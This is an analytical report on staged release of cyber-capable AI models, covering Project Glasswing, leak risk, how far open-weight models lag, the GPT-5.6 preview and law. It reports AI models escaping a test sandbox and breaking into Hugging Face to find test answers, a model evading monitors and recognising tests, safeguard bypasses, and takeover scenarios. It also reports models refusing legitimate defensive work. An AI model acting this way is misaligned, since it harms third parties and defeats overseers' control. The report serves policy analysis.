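Anthropic also planned to introduce and refine new cyber safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model that was less dangerous than Mythos Preview. If the safeguards fail on such a model, the harm is limited because *h* is small, and a public release lets many more people test them than a release to trusted partners would. But safeguards that work on a weaker model may not work on a stronger one. Attackers have less reason to work on a model that can do less for them, and a stronger model may behave in ways the classifiers have not encountered. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic still thought that no developer it knew of, including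 itself, had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

### What defenders found, and how much they fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Part of the increase came from the team becoming much better at steering models and filtering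 out false reports, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often write the fixes. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. By 2 November, across all severities and all Claude models, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). About 30,000 more possible flaws had yet to be checked or reported.

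The delay occurs because people have to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The share patched may understate the benefit, since maintainers may repair the worst flaws first and some fix flaws without announcing it. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many have done so.

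Some security specialists doubted the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic wanted to be trusted without releasing details. The Firefox and open-source tests do little to rebut him on finding flaws, because they mainly show that the model was better at exploiting them.

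*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's published records after about five months. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the partners' findings were overrated to the same degree, the number of serious flaws would fall from 10,000 to about 5,600, which is still a lot to find in under two months.

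Some of this work doesn't need a restricted model. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could work that quickly largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

### Three times that decide the benefit

The value of a head start depends on three lengths of time:

- *T* is the time from the start of defenders' access until attackers have an equal model.
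- *F* is the time defenders need to find a flaw, confirm it and report it.
- *R* is the time from the report until people have installed a repair.

Suppose, pessimistically, that attackers find the flaw as soon as they have the model. If defenders get no early access, both sides start on the same day, and attackers can exploit the flaw for F + R days. With early access, defenders start T days sooner. Attackers then have F + R − T days, or none if T is longer than F + R. The head start therefore prevents T or F + R days of exposure, whichever is smaller.

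The table shows how long attackers could exploit three kinds of software. The values of *F* and *R* are illustrative.

| Software | F | R | No head start | T = 90 | T = 150 | T = 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 30 | 30 | 60 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-source library inside other products | 60 | 120 | 180 days | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Factory controller updated once a year | 60 | 365 | 425 days | 335 | 275 | 215 |

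A 60-day head start is enough for the browser's users, and a longer one doesn't help them. The factory remains vulnerable for most of a year even with three months' notice. Developers can't hold a model back long enough for the slowest defenders, so they have to decide which software the head start is meant to protect.

While attackers still have time to exploit a flaw, cutting a day from *R* does as much good as adding a day to *T*, without making anyone wait longer for the model. Anthropic's plan to shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them is therefore sensible. In May, the company said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is too low if it counts only finished patches, and it excludes the time people take to install them.

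*T* also depends on the developer's own next release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after Glasswing began. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely, the head start would have ended then, even if no rival had caught up.

#### When a repair reveals the flaw

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because attackers also need time to find a flaw. But they need much less time once a fix is public, since they can look for the flaw in the code that changed. Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive the update that contains it.

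*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, although the researchers had first spent much more on building and testing their setup. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. The most recent Firefox attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, so the next attempt should be harder.

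Defenders working through a backlog of AI-found flaws therefore have to release the repairs carefully. A week between publishing a repair and delivering it may do little harm before attackers have an equally capable model, but can be long enough for an attack once they do. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week.

### How long until attackers catch up

For closed models with good safeguards, *T* depends mostly on how far open-weight models lag behind. The shortest current estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which found that on 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on a general measure of capability. In May, the research group Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months (*Open-weight models*).

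The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to be wider in cybersecurity than in general. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months. A developer that used the general figure would probably underestimate how much time defenders have.

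GLM-5.3 shows how long the lag was for Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, anyone could download the weights 143 days after Glasswing began. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Anthropic's results, which Vonk (2026) lists in *Open weights, no brakes*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

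Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its caution was justified. Barry's index also places GLM-5.3 at a level that closed models had reached before Mythos Preview. But the index combines many cyber tests, while ExploitBench measures the skill that worried Anthropic most, so about five months is the better estimate for that skill. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and the first open one came within three months.

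The lag was similar for the next generation of models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model whose weights came out in November with one that Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

Attackers may not need an equally capable model, because open-weight models are often cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. At DeepSeek's prices, the same number of tokens would cost $1.19 with its open-weight V4-Pro. V4-Pro is weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

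Z.ai also gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay, so the makers of open-weight models can offer a head start too. In the example above, a 14-day head start would reduce the browser's exposure from 60 days to 46 and the library's from 180 to 166. This is a small benefit, but the delay is also short.

### How a narrow stage leaks

A few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group on Discord that got in through a contractor's environment. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Fortune (2026), the group had used the model continuously and still had access about two weeks later. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the access affected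 its own systems.

*T* was zero for this group. A leak to people who are merely curious does little damage, but a criminal group or an intelligence service could have gained access the same way and would have had stronger reasons to hide it.

Every additional partner makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 64% with 50 partners and 98% with 200. Each organisation's true chance is unknown, and Anthropic requires new partners to meet security standards. But a programme large enough to protect most critical software probably can't stay secret from every capable attacker.

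Leaked access is still much less serious than leaked weights, because Anthropic can cut it off. The two weeks suggest that Anthropic needs to notice leaked access faster. A developer could give each partner its own credentials and usage limits, and look for use that doesn't match the partner's work.

### The disclosures of autumn 2026

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October, which people called "Black October". The wave included PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, and flaws in GitLab, a service for managing code. Lambert saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise.

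A surge in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws first, as early access is supposed to let them, and doesn't by itself show that attacks have increased. Lambert also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers that industry a poor indicator of new harm because of its long history of hacks.

The disclosures came more than six months after Project Glasswing began, so a head start for selected defenders can still leave critical flaws in widely used software. They came about two months after Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, but the timing alone doesn't show that open models caused so many disclosures.

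The people who respond to such incidents were under strain. Lambert sees this as the system working, with more people and money going into repairs, and expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. If that is right, early access makes some of the disruption happen sooner, and defenders have to patch hurriedly for a while whether or not anyone attacks.

### Biology has less to patch

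Anthropic expects to face this problem again in other fields where a model helps both attackers and defenders. Biology is the obvious candidate, but a head start would probably help defenders much less there.

Defenders can't fix human susceptibility to a virus the way a software company fixes a flaw, by making one repair and sending it to everyone. The nearest equivalents are vaccines, drugs, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment, which take years to develop or install. If a vaccine takes 1,000 days to develop, test and distribute, a head start of 150 days removes only 15% of the period in which an attacker could cause an outbreak. The lag may also differ from AISI's estimates for cyber, which AISI warns against applying to other capabilities.

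Searching for new threats is also more dangerous in biology than in software. A software flaw becomes nearly harmless once everyone has installed the fix, so defenders can search for flaws freely if they keep their findings secret for a while. But a new way to make a virus more dangerous may remain a threat for decades. Asking many trusted biologists to look for such methods could create the information that the developer wants to keep from attackers.

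Some biological defences can be updated quickly, as software can. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and early access to a model could help them find sequences that their screening programs miss. Laboratories that design diagnostic tests could also benefit. A developer needs to give only a few specialists early access for these purposes, and it has little reason to withhold the model's other functions from the public. The chance to find a fault in the model's safeguards is still the stronger reason for a limited release stage in biology.

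### Who is left outside

Project Glasswing began with some of the world's richest technology companies. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the Discord group had access before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had them, at most about 0.1% of that number.

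Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. A hospital that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes without using Mythos Preview itself. This approach helps organisations that mainly run other people's software, provided they install the updates. It doesn't help a small company with flaws in code it wrote itself, or a town whose water controls nobody has updated for years.

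Access alone would not be enough for many defenders. A thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD cost Anthropic nearly $20,000, and someone then has to confirm and fix any flaws they find. A volunteer who already has too many bug reports may need another programmer more than a tool that finds more bugs. Anthropic offers access to open-source maintainers and has given money to groups that help them, but with 12% of the reported flaws patched in November, the help hasn't kept up with the number of reports.

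Others think that open models are the fairer solution. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. The article also gives the opposing view that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Equal access therefore favours whoever can act on it faster, and small organisations are usually slow.

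The software developer who writes as jyn credits Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with doing a lot of good before the capability became openly available, though both later became paid products. Small organisations probably benefit most from the head start through fixes that reach them automatically. An AI developer could therefore choose its next partners by how many people their updates reach and how quickly those people install them. It could favour an overworked maintainer of a common library over another large bank.

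## What holding back public access costs

The worked calculation counted the same loss for each day the public waits for a model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from AI Futures, the group behind the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, raises a more serious objection. It argues that a delay can itself be dangerous, because the company keeps using and improving its models while everyone else waits. The post tentatively advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

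### The argument for a small gap

The author mainly fears a catastrophic takeover, either by an AI with goals nobody intended or by one that serves a few people. Both kinds could start inside a company. Employees use a model for AI research, the model helps build a more capable successor, and the company uses that successor for the next round. Once AI does nearly all of this work, the model doing it also shapes the goals of later models.

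The author expects that once one of those models could take over, it will be too late to keep that model from the public. By then, it might have learned to appear safe or to work against restrictions, and it would be so useful that companies and governments would be eager to deploy it. The company should therefore act before it hands its research to the earlier model, rather than wait for a safety check at public release.

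Delaying release widens the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can use. The public has less time to notice and respond to what AI can do, and the company has abilities that nobody else has. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* illustrates this concern, though it isn't evidence for it. In the scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see progress accelerate, which is one reason nobody acts effectively.

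The author judges the effect on misuse separately for different periods:

- Over weeks or months, a delay probably reduces misuse because fewer people have the model.
- Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear. Public release helps people understand the risks and lets more defenders prepare.
- Over the longer term, a delay is likely to be harmful, though not conclusively. The worst threats may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent, and society's general readiness would then matter more than any particular defence.

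The first judgement fits what happened with Claude Mythos Preview, whose early users fixed many flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. The third depends on a forecast that nobody can test yet. The author also thought Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because models at that level posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That may be right, but a model can cause many ordinary break-ins without a catastrophe, and in April Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to prevent them.

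### How much of the gap comes from staging

According to the post, Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. The public first got a closely related model, Fable 5, 105 days later, on 9 June. Project Glasswing, the narrow stage, took up the last 63 of those days, or 60%. At the rate METR measured, time horizons grow about 1.9-fold in 105 days. If the doubling time were half as long, the same delay would leave the public behind by a factor of almost four.

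OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra internally weeks before launch, but the narrow release stage lasted only days. Skipping that stage would hardly have reduced the gap between internal use and public access, since most of it came from testing and building safeguards. The objection therefore applies much more to long stages like Glasswing than to short ones.

A delay makes the jumps between public models larger only if the company skips models. If a company finishes a model every two months and releases each one four months late, the public still gets a new model every two months, and each jump is as large as it would have been without the delay. At METR's rate, skipping every second model would make each jump about 2.2-fold instead of 1.5-fold. Anthropic partly avoided this by selling Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 before it released Fable 5.

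Companies could always keep publicly available models well behind their best ones, so that defenders have a long lead. This would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. If a company later gave up and released its best model, the public would face a large jump in capability with little preparation.

One reply to the post is that selected outsiders can test a model during the delay. The post's author thinks this misses most of the benefits of public release. That view seems too pessimistic about finding faults, since a single team at Amazon found the bypass in Fable 5. It is more convincing about concentration of power, because a few hundred organisations with access are still a small group. A company can make the public more aware by publishing what it knows. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes one example, the 244-page system card that Anthropic published for Mythos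 Preview. But a long technical document reaches far fewer people than a product does.

Another reply is that wide release speeds up rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train on its answers. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release but guesses, without estimating either, that the benefits outweigh it. When rivals catch up, power is less concentrated, but the leading company has less time to be careful. Whether that seems like a good trade depends on how much one trusts the leader to use its lead for safety. A developer could block the use of its model for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun to try, but this might also stop some outside safety research.

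If only one company follows the recommendation to slow development, it may just fall behind. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that pausing while less careful rivals continue "could result in a world that is less safe". OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training that summer shows that a leading company can slow down for a short time, but it is little evidence about whether one could pause for a year.

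The author also accepts that delaying public access may be worthwhile as a step towards slowing internal work. The export controls on Fable 5 may have done both, delaying public access and slowing internal work, since they also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

### Harm before any release

Staged release does not reduce harm that starts inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three sources: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Theft is the hardest of these to undo, and the weights remain worth stealing until they are deleted, even if the company stops using the model.

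The clearest example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that protect the public product, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The models also got into accounts on four other services.

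No customer or outside attacker took part, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a limited-release stage of any length would have made no difference. The models were also less protected during the test than the public product was, so in this respect the internal use was riskier than a release.

The earlier comparison between a 30-day narrow stage and 30 more days of internal testing assumed that the extra testing exposes nobody to harm. But tests of hacking ability do expose people to harm if the models can get out of the test environment, and the risk grows with the number of tests. This weakens the case for longer internal testing as an alternative to staging. Hiring outside testers doesn't remove the risk. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its unreleased models had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly, according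 to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article republished by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu.

There may have been warnings before the break-in. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a timeline in which OpenAI's models cheated in a similar way during training weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and the behaviour came back within days. If the timeline is right, a longer pause in training might have prevented the break-in.

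METR recommends testing models before wide internal use, protecting their weights better, and telling the public more about unreleased models. It still considers testing before release necessary, but thinks companies have put too much of their effort into it.

### Staging the first internal use

OpenAI applied some of the logic of staged release inside the company by testing Astra's alignment and restricting its use for a period before staff used it widely. It also encrypted the saved versions of the model and monitored its reasoning and actions. When the monitor finds a serious problem, it alerts people who can stop the work.

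One of OpenAI's tests simulated the Hugging Face incident. The models had to solve very hard hacking tasks, and could try to cheat by attacking nearby decoy systems. OpenAI reports that Sol targeted the decoys 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI cautions that finding no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in other situations. Astra often recognises when it is being tested, and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage.

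Admitting fewer users to a public stage helps prevent misuse, but an internal stage has to guard against danger from the model itself, and a single agent with too many permissions may be enough to cause harm. Ten employees whose agents can reach the whole company network may create more risk than a thousand whose agents can't reach the internet. The first internal stage should therefore restrict what agents can access and how long they can work unsupervised. OpenAI's description of the restricted period doesn't give its length or the result that would end it, so outsiders can't judge how strict it was.

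The AI Futures post proposes that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, reversing the usual order. This would remove the gap between internal use and public release where it is most dangerous, but the public could end up using a model that its developer had hardly tried at work. It would also prevent a developer from refining safeguards internally first, as OpenAI did with Astra's monitoring. The post acknowledges that internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment, but favors starting in less sensitive settings. For example, staff could use a new model for sales reports and customer support before the company gives it access to the training code.

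### The government's request on GPT-5.6

In June 2026, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to start with a limited release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did not want. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

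The government was also still working out how to test such models. An executive order that month had created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Part of the delay may therefore have come from the unfinished process rather than anything officials had found in the model.

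The preview began on 26 June. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) said the government approved them individually. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The company accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release.

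Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared OpenAI's model after technical tests and talks with the company's executives. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Much less is known about what those 13 days achieved. OpenAI had hoped feedback from partners would help it reduce unnecessary refusals. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of wide release, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users can easily retry a blocked request on a weaker model. But the card's summary doesn't attribute the safeguards or the retry option to the preview, and the press reports of the clearance give no test results.

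With the earlier numbers for a known danger, a 13-day stage is worthwhile if it has at least an 8% chance of finding a serious flaw that OpenAI then fixes. The earlier guess for trusted business customers doing ordinary work was 5%, below that threshold. Government testers could easily raise the chance above 8%, but they could have tested the model without 20 companies using it. The preview was therefore worthwhile mainly if the alternative was to give nobody else access until the government testers had finished.

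### What the law requires before release

Laws on advanced AI models in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information. None requires developers to release a model in stages.

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when deploying such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

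The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but leaves out access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The report is therefore due when the first ordinary customers get access, even if there are only 20 of them. A company that gives the model only to red-teamers doesn't have to publish anything yet.

SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the reduced maximum is 0.2% of that revenue.

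Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. Three of the four kinds of incident the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also requires the transparency report before or at deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As introduced in January, the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gave developers 72 hours to report an incident,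 compared with 15 days in California.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, according to the AI Futures post. To offer such a model in the EU, the developer has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against cyberattacks. In August 2026, the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, according to the article republished by Lieu's office. Regulators could use those powers to hold back a particular model, which might amount to a stage of narrow access, but the Act doesn't require such a stage for every release.

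The AI Futures post raises the concern that such laws encourage companies to delay public release but not internal use. In California, at least, a careful developer should face little delay, because it would do the assessments anyway and can publish the report on release day. The stronger criticism is that a company can keep its risk assessment confidential if it keeps its best model internal, but has to publish a summary if it sells that model.

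### Lost benefits, unequal access and commercial motives

Restricted access to AI models hindered Hugging Face while it was under attack. Anthropic's models refused to help because the work looked too much like hacking, so the company turned to an open Chinese model, Fortune (2026) reported. AI then helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. The software developer Simon Willison sees the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

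The example involves blocked functions, though, rather than a delayed public release. The loss was also modest because a good substitute existed. It would be larger for a defender who needed something only the most capable model could do, and an attacker with a stolen account might already have that model.

The GPT-5.6 delay also cost customers money because it applied to the whole family of models, including the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company that spent $1,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could have switched to Terra paid about $6,500 extra over the 13 days. For 10,000 such companies, the total would be $65 million. Some of that is money transferred to OpenAI rather than a loss to society, but the figure leaves out any work that was too expensive to do at the old price. If Sol's hacking ability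 was the main worry, releasing the weaker models first would have avoided much of this cost, although OpenAI rated all three High in cybersecurity.

Early access also gives some businesses an advantage over others. OpenAI did not name its 20 partners, so a company could have been competing with one of them without knowing it. Two weeks of early access will rarely decide which company wins, but two months with Mythos Preview might have mattered more to a security firm that was left out. When officials approve the customers, companies also have a reason to seek political favour. None of the reports on GPT-5.6 suggests that officials favoured particular companies, but favouritism would be hard to detect without a public list of customers or public criteria for approving them.

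There is less evidence that developers restrict access to make money. The clearest case was unrelated to safety. OpenAI planned to limit an unusually fast version of Sol, running on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, to selected customers until it had more capacity. A developer short of computing power loses less revenue by limiting access than one with capacity to spare, and could present the shortage as caution. Withholding a model also keeps rivals from copying it and leaves the developer's own staff as its main users for a while.

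Other incentives favour wide release. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, which gave them a reason to show growing sales. OpenAI also publicly objected to the limits on GPT-5.6. There is no direct evidence that either company staged a release to sell exclusivity. Outsiders could check the motive more easily if developers announced at the start what would end a narrow stage. A stage meant for safety should end because of a test result, while one caused by a shortage of computing power should end when the company has more chips.
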